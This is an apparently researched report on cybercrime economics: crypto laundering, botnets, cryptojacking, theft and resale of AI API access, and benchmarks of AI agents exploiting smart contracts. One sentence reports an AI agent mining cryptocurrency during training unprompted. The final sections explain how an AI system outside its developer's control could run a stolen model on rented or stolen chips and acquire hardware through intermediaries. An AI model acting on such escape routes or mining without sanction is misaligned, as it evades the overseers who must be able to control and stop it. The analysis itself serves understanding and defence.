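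Recent thefts have taken months to launder. Chainalysis found that North Korean hackers usually move the proceeds of a large theft through laundering services over about 45 days. Three weeks after the Binance theft, about $2.35 billion was still untouched in the attackers' wallets, and Elliptic saw little sign of the stolen funds being converted into ordinary money. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Reuters that the laundering could take months or years, and that the thieves "don't have to get a lot off" for the theft to be worthwhile, since the total stolen was about a sixth of North Korea's estimated yearly economic output.

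### Criminals who barely hide their money

Many criminals with smaller sums skip most of these steps. Castaño and colleagues traced the ransom payments in the leaked LockBit records and found that most of the money went to two collecting addresses that appear to belong to exchanges. Each address had handled more than 200,000 bitcoin. The sample is only 19 ransom addresses, and the researchers inferred who owned the collecting addresses. Workers at the Conti ransomware gang also had their pay sent to exchanges that check customers' identities.

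Launderers use such exchanges too. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, found that a Russian who specialised in moving cryptocurrency for North Korea's weapons programme had an account at the exchange HTX. The US Treasury links an address at Binance to a launderer for the Sinaloa drug cartel. That address received more than $700,000, nearly all of it from accounts at Coinbase, an American exchange.

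An identity check stops a criminal only if the exchange looks at where the money came from and acts on what it finds, or if police who learn the name can make an arrest. A ransomware affiliate living in Russia therefore has less reason to worry about an exchange knowing his name than a criminal in a country that would arrest him. Exchanges appear to be getting harder for thieves to use. According to Global Ledger, direct transfers from thieves to exchanges fell sharply in the second half of 2025, and more of the money went to trading services that have no central operator.

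### A tax on most thieves, a delay for the largest

For most intruders, laundering takes a share of the proceeds, as a tax would. All the ransoms that Chainalysis traced in 2025 came to about 1% of the laundering it counted that year, so a gang with $5 million to launder needs only a tiny part of the available capacity. It might lose a fifth of the money to brokers, which is much less than it loses when victims refuse to pay.

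Freezes and reversals matter more than fees, and they depend on what the thief steals:

| Theft | Amount thieves tried to take | Blocked, frozen or recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Five US organisations' bank accounts | $5.0 million | 79% |
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Almost $1 billion | About 93% |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.46 billion | 5% |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.36 billion | 45% |

If the Binance thieves sold what remained at a 20% discount, they would have about $2.8 billion, or 44% of what they took. On the same terms, the Bybit thieves would have about 76%. These are upper limits, since investigators may still seize more, but they are several times what the bank thieves could hope for. Across all the thefts Global Ledger studied in 2025, issuers and exchanges froze 9.5% of the money and victims got back 6.5%.

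The difficulty of laundering comes closer to limiting how much a thief can gain when the thief has a huge sum and no organisation. In 2016 the hacker Ilya Lichtenstein stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex, and he and his wife spent more than five years laundering part of it. They had moved only about a fifth of the coins when US authorities seized the rest in early 2022, about 94,000 bitcoin worth $3.6 billion by then. A government that steals coins can wait for years, keep its launderers out of reach of foreign police and pay suppliers who accept coins, none of which a couple in New York could do safely.

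Police can also make laundering more expensive by closing the services that thieves use. German authorities dismantled eXch, and German and Swiss authorities later disrupted the mixer Cryptomixer. But the Binance thieves still found places to swap and mix their coins, and Tornado Cash, a mixer on which the US has lifted sanctions, handled 70% of the mixing that Global Ledger tracked in the first half of 2026. The evidence so far suggests that closures move laundering to other services more than they reduce it.

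### What AI agents can take from smart contracts

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out according to their code. If the code has a flaw, an attacker can use it to make the contract pay the wrong person, without deceiving an employee or stealing a key. The attacker takes the money in the same step as breaking in, so skill at finding flaws turns into cryptocurrency more directly than in any other kind of intrusion.

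In December 2025, Anthropic published a test of how well AI agents can steal from smart contracts. Researchers working with the company built the test, SCONE-bench, from 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, they made a private copy of the blockchain as it stood just before the attack, so the real ledger was unaffected, and gave an agent an hour to find the flaw and write a working exploit. They valued the coins the agent took at their price at the time of the original attack.

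Together, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts, for a simulated total of $550 million. Many of these attacks were public knowledge when the models were trained, so a model might have memorized the answer. The 34 contracts that attackers exploited after March 2025 are better evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, worth up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 alone took about $4.5 million, about $3.5 million of it from a single case, so the agents' takings were as uneven as those of human thieves.

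These contracts all had flaws already known to be worth exploiting, but a real attacker has to search through contracts that mostly have none. The researchers therefore ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, again on a private copy. Each agent found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total.

GPT-5's run over all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which gives:

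*cost per flaw found = $3,476 ÷ 2 ≈ $1,738*

*average takings per flaw = $3,694 ÷ 2 = $1,847*

The profit is $109 per flaw before laundering costs. Selling the stolen cryptocurrency to a broker at a 10% discount would have turned that into a loss. If the cost of running the agent halved, profit per flaw would rise to about $980. The researchers estimated that simulated takings on the 2025 contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. That trend is based on a few contracts and cannot continue for long once agents can empty most of the contracts in the test.

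Arthur Gervais and Liyi Zhou had reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2025 with an agent called A1. They calculated that if one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, an attacker breaks even when a flaw is worth about $6,000, while a defender who earns a 10% reward for reporting it breaks even at about $60,000. Between those values, only attackers profit from finding flaws, unless contract owners offer larger rewards or run the agents themselves.

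Later models are better at the technical part. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published EVMbench, a test built from 120 serious flaws that human auditors had found. When agents had to drain a contract's funds, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 72% of attempts, compared with 32% for GPT-5, released six months earlier. The test doesn't measure how much an attacker would earn, and OpenAI acknowledged that heavily used contracts get more scrutiny and may be harder to exploit.

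An attacker of a given skill would probably steal less on a live blockchain than in a simulation. Automated traders watch for profitable transactions and can copy an exploit and run it first. The operators of some contracts can halt them partway through an attack. Other thieves are also searching for flaws and may empty a contract first. Four days after Anthropic's agents found one of the two new flaws, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

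The amount available to steal also limits profits. The agents searched nearly 3,000 contracts and found flaws worth less than $4,000, so running ten times as many agents over the same contracts would have added cost and probably little income. Older contracts that many auditors have checked hold larger sums. Thieves sometimes find flaws in them, as in the trading platforms Cetus ($223 million) and Balancer ($128 million) in 2025. A theft the size of Balancer's would pay for about 100 million runs at $1.22 each.

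In 2026, though, stolen keys and attacks on the bridges that move coins between blockchains accounted for most of the losses outside Binance. An agent good only at reading contract code would have missed most of that money. Incidents rose from 120 to 325 and the average haul shrank, which is roughly what cheap automated searching would produce, but the tallies don't record how thieves found their targets.

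## Botnets and cryptojacking

A hijacked computer can earn money for a botnet operator even if its owner has nothing worth stealing and would never pay a ransom. As long as the machine stays switched on, the operator can charge other people to use its processor, its internet connection and its address on an ordinary home or office network.

Each machine earns very little, usually between one cent and one dollar a day, so the operator needs thousands of them.

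### Who pays for a hijacked machine

Botnet operators have five main lines of business, including spam, click fraud and denial-of-service attacks. In spam, hijacked machines send advertising emails, and the money comes from people who buy the product. In click fraud, the operator runs web pages that carry advertisements and has the machines click on them, so advertisers pay for clicks that don't come from real customers. Denial-of-service attacks flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. People with a grudge or a rival buy these attacks through websites known as booters.

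A fourth group of customers pays to route web traffic through a hijacked machine so that the traffic appears to come from an ordinary household. Cryptojacking is the only one of the five that needs no customer, because the cryptocurrency's network pays whoever does the computing.

### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

In the spring of 2008, researchers in California infiltrated a large botnet called Storm to measure how much spam earns. Storm's operators sent instructions to their spamming machines through other hijacked machines that acted as relays. The researchers ran eight relays and changed the web links in the spam passing through, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. The recipients would have received the same spam without the experiment. The copy of Storm's online pharmacy showed an error at checkout, so the researchers took no money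 and counted each attempt to buy as a sale.

| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

The campaign made 28 sales, one for every 12.4 million messages, for a total of $2,731.88. All but one were for male-enhancement products. The researchers estimated that their relays handled about 1.5% of Storm, so the whole botnet would have sold about $7,000 of pills a day on average, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. If it had been active every day, it would have sold about $3.5 million a year. With so few sales, chance alone could make the true figures a third lower or nearly 50% higher, and the researchers warned against applying their rates to other campaigns.

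Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million messages at the time. Sending this campaign at that price would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times its revenue. The researchers therefore suspected that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy on their own behalf, since only someone who already controlled the machines could make a profit.

The data also allow a rough estimate of what one machine earned. An average of 23 spamming machines connected to each relay, so if the eight relays covered 1.5% of the botnet, about 12,000 machines were working at any moment. Each brought in about 57 cents of sales a day, and the pharmacy probably kept about half of that.

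A machine that sends spam soon becomes less useful. Mail servers check blocklists before accepting a message, and four in five of the machines that reported on their deliveries appeared on a widely used one. Half of the machines listed after the researchers saw them receive orders were listed within 90 minutes.

### Why payment was the hard part

In a later study from 2011, researchers, including some who had also studied Storm, examined everything a spammer needs to turn an email into money and tried to find which part would be hardest to replace. They bought medicines, fake watches and pirated software from sites advertised in spam, then traced the web addresses, the servers, the shippers and the banks that received the card payments.

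Shops that advertised through spam could easily replace most of the services they relied on. A new web address could cost less than a dollar, and there were thousands of hosting companies. But the 76 purchases for which the team had payment details went through only 13 banks, and three of those banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam advertising them. A shop that lost its bank had to find another that would knowingly accept such business. Opening an account directly took days or weeks, and the team found no middleman who could provide one in less than five days.

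The team kept buying for another four months. Several sellers switched banks in that time, but the team found only one bank it hadn't seen before. One weakness of the study is that the team didn't buy from every site and assumed that sites selling under the same brand used the same bank, though its test purchases almost always supported this.

Machines were much easier to add than merchant accounts. The Storm researchers estimated that the botnet could recruit 3,500 to 8,500 new machines a day through its own spam, which tricked people into installing the malware. A pharmacy would wait at least five days for one new merchant account. He and Loh cite the bank finding as an early example of the imbalance behind their trilemma.

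Spammers gave up much of their income to avoid this problem. They were independent contractors who earned a commission of 25% to 60%, according to a talk by Savage (2013), a computer scientist who worked on both studies. The programme they worked for handled payments, customer service and delivery, and Savage puts its profit at 16.3%. About 10% of the spammers brought in about 80% of the revenue, a concentration similar to that among ransomware affiliates.

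A 2011 study proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain kinds of payment to the few banks that served spammers. Investigators could update the list of those banks by making a few undercover purchases, faster than a shop could open a new account. Defenders don't have this speed advantage when they block machines or web addresses.

### Checking the estimates for each activity

The most convenient comparison of botnet businesses comes from Putman, Abhishta and Nieuwenhuis (2018), in *Business Model of a Botnet*. They took one published case for each of four activities and estimated the operator's monthly income and costs. Dividing by the number of machines and by 30 days gives:

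| Activity | Machines | Monthly income | Income per machine per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service attacks | 30,000 | $26,000 | $0.03 |
| Spam | 10,000 | $300,000 | $1 |
| False advertising clicks | 140,000 | Up to $25 million | Up to $6 |
| Bank fraud | 30,000 | $18.8 million | $21 |

Only the figure for attacks is close to what an operator would receive for the use of the machines, and it depends on an estimate of how many machines a booter needed. The booter carried out about 800,000 attacks in a year, so it earned about 39 cents per attack.

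The spam estimate of $300,000 a month pairs an income with a sending rate that is too high for it. The income, $3.5 million a year, is the same as the 2008 estimate for the whole Storm botnet, but Putman and colleagues assign it to 10,000 machines that send 360 million emails an hour. Storm sent roughly a tenth as many pharmacy emails. At Storm's rate of sales per message, the faster botnet would have sold about $2 million of pills a month.

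The click-fraud figure is much too high. It comes from an estimate that the ZeroAccess botnet cost advertisers $900,000 a day, but advertising networks and other middlemen take a share of that money before it reaches the operator. Other estimates of the losses are also far lower. Microsoft, which helped disrupt ZeroAccess in December 2013, put the losses at about $2.7 million a month across nearly two million infected computers. That is less than five cents per computer per day, even if the operators received all of it.

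Bank fraud is different because its $21 a day comes from emptying the owners' bank accounts, which a thief can do only once or twice. Putman and colleagues count everything stolen as income and allow 3% for the money mules who move it, although mules typically kept about 10% and banks often reversed the transfers.

These errors affect the study's main conclusion, that set-up costs are nearly insignificant. Putman and colleagues estimate that an operator can pay others to infect machines for about 9 cents each, the midpoint of prices that ranged from $7 to $180 per thousand machines. That cost is trivial if a machine earns a dollar a day, but takes more than a week to recover if it earns a cent a day.

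### Renting out home connections

Websites can see each visitor's internet address, and many distrust addresses that belong to data centres. Someone who wants to open hundreds of fake accounts or use a stolen card therefore prefers to appear to be connecting from a home in the right city. Services called residential proxies sell access to home internet connections that make this possible. Some customers have lawful uses for them, such as comparing prices between countries or collecting data from websites. Some of the connections come from people who agreed to share them, though the agreement may be buried in the terms of a free app.

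In May 2024, US prosecutors charged YunHe Wang with operating 911 S5, one of the largest criminal services. The service had access to more than 19 million internet addresses, and prosecutors say Wang earned about $99 million from it between 2018 and 2022. That is about $5 per address over more than four years, although one computer can have many addresses over time. Customers filed an estimated 560,000 fraudulent claims for US unemployment benefits, with confirmed losses of more than $5.9 billion. That is about 60 times what Wang earned, so most of the value again went to those who knew how to use the access.

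In May 2025, prosecutors charged four men over Anyproxy and 5socks, two services that rented out hijacked home routers. The services had earned more than $46 million in about two decades. 5socks advertised over 7,000 connections, at prices from $9.95 to $110 a month. If the services typically had 7,000 connections, each earned about 90 cents a day. They may have had far fewer working at once, in which case each earned more.

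An infected device's internet connection can earn more than its processor because an operator can rent the same connection to several customers, and because doing so uses so little of the machine that the owner may never notice. Operators seem to agree. In 2025, Aisuru, a botnet of routers and cameras, carried out some of the largest denial-of-service attacks ever recorded. That October, Brian Krebs reported that its operators had begun renting the devices to proxy services, which draws less attention than attacks.

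Criminals also no longer have to wait for people to make a mistake online. In July 2025, Google sued the unidentified operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than 10 million cheap Android devices such as television boxes, many of them sold with the malware already installed. In January 2026, Google disrupted IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks, and said it had cut the number of devices available to the network by millions. In March 2026, US, Canadian and German authorities seized infrastructure behind Aisuru and three other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices.

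### Mining on other people's computers

Some cryptocurrencies pay people to do computing work that keeps the ledger secure. Miners' computers guess answers to a mathematical puzzle, and the first to find a valid answer receives new coins. Each guess is called a hash. On average, a miner's share of the coins equals their share of all the guesses. Small miners would wait a very long time to win alone, so most join a pool, which combines their guesses and divides the coins.

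Ordinary computers can't compete with the specialised machines that mine bitcoin, so cryptojackers mostly mine Monero, whose mining puzzle is designed to suit ordinary processors. Monero's hidden transactions also make laundering easier.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, studied about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019, of which about 1.2 million were miners or their supporting programs. A miner has to identify itself to a mining pool to be paid, so the team could extract the criminals' wallet addresses from the malware. Many pools publish what they pay to each address. The team also grouped samples that shared wallets, servers or other infrastructure into campaigns.

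Researchers found 2,235 campaigns that had mined about 741,000 Monero coins, or 4.37% of all coins in circulation. The coins were worth about $58 million when the pools paid them out, though a criminal who sold later could have earned much more or less. One campaign earned about $20 million. The top ten mined about 60% of the coins, while 99% of campaigns earned fewer than 100 coins each, or less than $8,000 at the average value. The true total is higher because some pools publish nothing. The researchers found 4,980 email accounts registered with one such pool.

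Starting a cryptojacking campaign takes little money or skill. On criminal forums, a disguised mining program cost $35 on average, and one service built custom versions for $13. Some sellers gave their programs away and took 2% of the coins mined. About 18% of the Monero campaigns used standard mining software that anyone can download. Mining is simple enough that an AI agent has done it during training without being told to.

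Mining pools pay the criminals and can refuse to, as banks could in the spam trade. Some pools ban wallets used by a suspiciously large number of machines, and forum users recommended keeping a botnet below about 2,000 machines or hiding its size behind a single relay. But pools are much easier to replace than banks. Almost half of the campaigns used more than one, and forum users offered private pools with no such rules.

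### What 10,000 computers would earn in a day

The income from mining depends on four numbers:

*daily income = (your speed ÷ the network's speed) × coins paid out per day × price of a coin*

Kryptex, a mining service, put the Monero network's speed at 6.43 billion hashes a second in June 2026 and its daily payout at 430.59 coins. CoinWarz, which tracks mining statistics, gives a speed of 6.52 billion. Monero's price on 30 November was $394.13, according to finanzen.ch's *Monero* (2026).

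An ordinary computer might manage 2,000 hashes a second, so 10,000 of them would manage 20 million. If they all ran at full speed for 24 hours:

*(20 million ÷ 6.43 billion) × 430.59 × $394.13 ≈ $528*

That is about five cents per computer. But most owners switch their computers off at night, and a machine at full speed becomes slow and noisy enough for the owner to notice. Many mining programs therefore run only when the computer is idle, and some pause when the owner opens the program that shows what is using the processor. If the 10,000 machines each mined for eight hours a day at half speed, they would earn about $88 in total, or less than one cent each. They would have earned $65 at the lowest Monero price of the past year and $160 at the highest.

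Adding machines raises a criminal's income only up to a point, because the network pays out the same number of coins however many people mine. All Monero miners, honest and criminal, shared about $170,000 a day at these prices, or $62 million a year. A criminal who took every coin would earn less than a tenth of what Chainalysis traced in ransoms in 2025.

### One stolen cloud account

Cloud firms rent out computers by the hour, so a thief with a company's cloud login can start as many machines as the account allows and leave the company with the bill. The *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022), from the cloud security company Sysdig, traces about $8,100 of Monero to TeamTNT, a cryptojacker who attacked cloud systems. It estimates the cost to victims at more than $430,000, or about $53 for every $1 mined.

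*The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) explains where the $430,000 comes from. Sysdig's researchers mined on various machines rented from Amazon, found a median cost of about $11,000 per coin, and multiplied this by the roughly 40 coins they had traced. The calculation didn't use any victim's bill, and a company whose existing servers did the mining may only have lost speed, without paying anything extra. But the researchers probably missed some of TeamTNT's wallets, so the number of coins and the total damage could both be higher.

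TeamTNT, which may have been a single person, reportedly broke into more than 10,000 systems in one campaign. Even if all the traced coins came from that campaign, TeamTNT earned only about 81 cents per system.

A thief who runs up $10,000 of charges on a company's account in one day would mine 0.91 Monero coins at Sysdig's cost per coin, worth about $358 at the November price. But the Monero network has become about twice as fast since 2022, so a coin now takes about twice as much computing, and the thief would earn closer to $180. The November price is also roughly double the 2022 price, so the victim still pays more than $50 for each dollar the thief earns.

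Mining cryptocurrency is a very poor use of a stolen cloud account. A thief who could resell the computing time at a tenth of the normal price would earn more than five times as much, and one who needed the computing time could use it directly.

### Why income ends when owners clean their machines

Once a ransomware victim has paid, it makes no difference to the attacker's income if the victim removes the malware. A botnet operator is paid by the day, so each machine must keep working long enough to cover the cost of infecting it:

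*profit per machine = daily income × days before the owner cleans it − cost of infecting it*

A computer that mines quietly for 0.9 cents a day must stay infected for about 11 days to make a profit at the 9-cent price that Putman and colleagues use. Running it at full speed would recover the cost in two days, but the owner would probably find the malware sooner. Restarting a camera or router is enough to remove Mirai, malware that built large botnets of such devices, but other infected machines may reinfect the device almost immediately unless the owner has also fixed the weakness that let the malware in.

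A botnet loses machines as their owners clean them, so its operator must keep infecting new ones to maintain its size. With 500 new machines a day that last 20 days each, a botnet levels off at 10,000. The new machines cost about $47 a day and the botnet earns about $88 from quiet mining, which leaves $41 before other expenses. If owners cleaned their machines after ten days, the botnet would shrink to 5,000 and earn $44 a day, and the operator would lose money. A police takedown can cut off all of the machines at once.

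Cryptojacking attracts people with little skill and few alternatives because it usually earns little. Putman and colleagues estimate that a programmer who spends four hours a day maintaining a botnet gives up about $62,000 a year in wages, or about $170 a day. A 10,000-machine botnet that mines quietly earns far less than that. The few campaigns that earn millions keep their machines hidden for years and update their software each time Monero changes its mining algorithm, which most cryptojackers don't bother to do. An intruder skilled enough to do that can usually earn more from a single company that pays a ransom than from mining on thousands of computers.

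## Stolen and rented computing power for AI

A thief who mines cryptocurrency on a stolen cloud account earns less than two cents for each dollar on the victim's bill. Using the account to run AI models pays much better, because AI companies charge high prices for their best models and many people will buy cheaper access without asking where it came from. Some intruders may also want the computing power for themselves. For example, an AI system running outside its developer's control would need chips to run on.

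### What thieves take

An API key is a long password that a program sends with each request so the AI company knows which customer to bill. Thieves find keys in code that programmers published by mistake, on poorly protected websites and in the files of companies they broke into. With a stolen cloud account, a thief can switch on the cloud firm's AI services or rent machines with AI chips. Thieves also use other people's machines, such as company servers that already run an AI model or home computers with good graphics cards.

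Sysdig described the theft of AI access through cloud accounts in 2024 and called it LLMjacking, after the large language models behind chatbots. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) estimated that a victim's bill could exceed $100,000 a day. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins, responded to several of these thefts in 2026. Some victims' bills grew by more than $100,000 in a single day, and some reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. In several cases, the victim's AI services were off until the attackers turned them on.

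### The theft from METR

METR, a non-profit that tests leading AI models, disclosed one of the best documented cases on 31 August 2026. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server, through a web app written largely by AI. The app was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently turned the login off and left the app open to the internet for several days in March. An attacker found the app, asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. METR suspects the attacker found the app by searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI.

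Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of AI services. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR lost no money, but the theft was also harder to notice because nobody was expecting a bill. METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. Staff were used to heavy traffic and odd error messages because they regularly run very large tests, and METR's usage dashboard didn't show everyone when requests exceeded the provider's limits.

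The thief only reached models that any customer can use. METR separately stores its keys to unreleased models and to models without the usual safeguards, and it believes that nobody reached those. In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to leading models. These hackers relied heavily on AI agents to look for weaknesses, but METR found no sign that they got in.

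### Reselling stolen access

Google's investigators found that some groups break into companies while others run "LLM mixers", services that collect stolen access and sell it to subscribers. A mixer called Jet Night offers unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250. One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 requests on a victim's keys in under eight hours, running up a bill of nearly $1 million, or just under $2 a request. At that price, about 30 requests use up a subscriber's monthly fee, which helps explain why Google thinks Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims noticed the theft and cancelled their keys.

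*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a marketplace called silver.inc that resells access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. If a reseller could sell everything it stole at those discounts, it would make $400,000 to $600,000 from a victim's $1 million bill. Mining cryptocurrency on the same account would earn less than $20,000. Jet Night probably earns much less from $1 million of stolen usage than silver.inc would, because its subscribers pay a flat fee.

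Cashing out is also easier than in most of the thefts described so far. Silver.inc accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal, and its customers are willing buyers with no reason to ask their bank to reverse the payment. The seller's main risks are running out of working keys and having a payment company close its account.

Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. They set up decoy AI servers that looked unprotected and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, about 970 a day. Attacks typically began within hours after a server appeared in search engines that list internet-connected machines. These figures show that many people are looking for AI servers to steal from, but not how much they steal or what silver.inc earns.

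Some thieves use stolen access for further break-ins instead of selling it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that stolen keys power an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums.

### How long the access lasts

How much a thief gets from a stolen key depends on how quickly the thief uses it and how soon the owner notices. Faster use can lead the owner to notice sooner, because a sudden large bill attracts attention.

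| Victim | Time until the theft stopped | Cost at the provider's prices |
|---|---|---|
| METR | About three weeks | About $600,000 |
| Small developer in Mexico | About two days | $82,314 |
| Company whose keys supplied Jet Night | Under eight hours | Nearly $1 million |

The Mexican company normally spent about $180 a month on AI, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). It asked Google to reduce the bill, but Google had not done so by early March. The thief who took the least per day, about $29,000 from METR, kept access the longest, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern. They are also unusual, since a victim who loses $200 is unlikely to make the news.

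Thieves can use up an account faster than a person can react. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) cites a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which attackers sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. A spending limit that automatically cuts off the key would stop this kind of theft, and METR has since added alerts to its keys where it can.

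### What stolen computing power can do

A stolen API key lets a thief use a model that stays on the provider's computers. The thief can't copy the model, and the provider can log requests, refuse some of them and cancel the key at any time. These limits may not matter much for writing code or sorting through stolen files, because those tasks look like ordinary work. An AI system that relied on stolen keys to keep running for months would have to keep finding new ones.

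A thief who steals a cloud account with access to AI chips can run an openly published model on them with no AI company watching. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google as listing chip rental among the ways thieves profit, though the large bills the article describes came from model use. Chips are hard to get even for paying customers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a run on them at the largest cloud firms and smaller ones. Cloud firms also usually limit how many chips an ordinary account may start, so a stolen company account may not be allowed to rent any.

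Memory largely determines which models a machine can run. A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and the machine needs to hold all of them in fast memory to answer at a useful speed. A small model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes (GB) and fits on many gaming computers. Companies don't publish the size of their leading models, but AI safety researchers have guessed that a compressed one takes up about 5,000 GB. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory, so a model that size would need 63 of them.

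Several machines can share a model that is too big for one. Each holds part of the model, works on the request and passes its result to the next machine. The researchers estimated that a very large model would send about 32 kilobytes between machines for each token (a word or part of a word). A data-centre connection that carries 1 GB a second could handle about 30,000 tokens a second. They thought this would probably work, though the chips might reach only 20% to 25% of their full speed because they would have to wait for data. An intruder who had also stolen a copy of a leading model could therefore run it on eight to twelve ordinary H100 servers.

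Home computers are much worse at this. A botnet of 1,000 machines, each with a 12 GB graphics card, would have 12,000 GB of graphics memory in total, but the 5,000 GB model would have to be split across about 417 of them, and each token would have to cross 417 home internet connections. If each crossing took a thirtieth of a second, the botnet would need about 14 seconds per token, or about two and a half hours for a 500-word answer. It could work on many answers at once, but whenever an owner switched off one of the 417 computers, all the work would stop until another machine replaced it.

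The operator would do better to run a separate small model on each machine. This would provide 1,000 weak assistants that can write emails or sort documents independently. Hijacked routers and cameras have too little memory even for a small model.

Training a model requires far more communication between chips than running one. The chips repeatedly calculate small corrections to the parameters and combine them before continuing. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a full set of corrections at two bytes each takes up about 16 GB. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need nearly two hours to send it, and training normally involves many thousands of these exchanges. Chips inside one server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second.

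Researchers have found ways to train models with less frequent exchanges between machines. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model of 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents, but the model was small and the machines were in data centres with good connections. In the same year, Meta trained the largest version of its open model Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on more than 16,000 H100s in one linked cluster. The training took about 31 million chip-hours. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in a 54-day period, nearly eight a day, most of them caused by hardware. A thief using other people's machines couldn't replace faulty parts, and the owner of 16,000 H100s would notice that they were in use.

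### What criminal money rents

An intruder can also sell stolen goods or extort money and then rent chips openly. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied rental prices on 28 November for the H100 and three newer Nvidia chips. Dividing a budget by the price and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the number of chips it can rent:

*chips for a year = budget ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760)*

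| Chip | Price per hour | Chips for a year with $1 million | Chips for a year with $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | 39 | 3,870 |
| H200 | $6.88 | 17 | 1,660 |
| B200 | $9.52 | 12 | 1,200 |
| B300 | $10.85 | 11 | 1,050 |

These prices are only approximate. In mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 by one measure, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon's listed price was $5.97 in IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). An intruder who rented from Amazon would get about half as many H100s as the table shows.

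An intruder with $1 million could rent 39 H100s for a year. Together they have about 3,100 GB of memory, enough to run small and medium-sized models but not a 5,000 GB model. The same money would rent 64 H100s, which could hold the larger model, for about seven months, or 16,000 H100s for less than a day.

With $100 million, the intruder could rent about 34 million H100-hours, slightly more than Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which is now two years old and well behind the leading models. Training would also require thousands of linked chips for months, as well as data and expertise. Running a stolen model would be a much better use of the money. The same amount would rent 3,870 H100s for a year, enough to run 60 copies at 64 chips per copy, and each copy could work on many tasks at once.

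Few criminals have $100 million. The $820 million in ransoms that Chainalysis traced in 2025 would rent about 32,000 H100s for a year if a single buyer had all of it. The roughly $2.8 billion that the Binance thieves might keep would rent more than 100,000 for a year.

The AI industry spends vastly more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. All traced ransoms equal about 0.1% of that:

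*$820 million ÷ $725 billion ≈ 0.0011*

The most that the Binance thieves could keep equals about 0.4% of the companies' spending. The comparison isn't exact, because that spending includes buildings and other equipment, and chips last for several years. Even so, criminal income on today's scale would not let anyone compete with these companies in training new models. It could still pay for many AI agents doing other work, such as further break-ins.

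Criminals who rent computing power now get less for their money because prices have risen. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that during 2026 the rental price had risen 160% for an Nvidia H200 GPU and 35% for an H100. Criminals who steal computing power avoid these increases because their victims pay the bill.

### Could an AI system buy chips without an owner?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether an AI system that had escaped its developer's control could turn stolen money into computing power. A sceptic in one online debate argued that the system's crimes would be hard to stop, but that it would be relatively easy to stop it from buying chips. Companies can refuse to sell to customers who can't prove their identity. The sceptic added that running more copies of itself would make the system easier to detect and shut down.

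Others replied that sellers would have trouble telling such a system apart from any other customer. It could pay people to buy chips in shops, or to set up a start-up that rents them. Gaming cards and data-centre chips are already spread around the world, most of them untracked, and some countries might not join in any restrictions. A system that had split itself into many separate groups, each with its own suppliers, would be hard to eliminate. One participant said they had rented three servers with eight H100s each in the previous week without any identity check.

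The defenders of this view conceded that they did not expect escaped systems to get 5% of the world's chips or to compete with a well-funded company, and that governments and sellers could make buying chips harder over time. The sceptic did not claim that sellers already refuse such customers. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many chips would be enough to matter.

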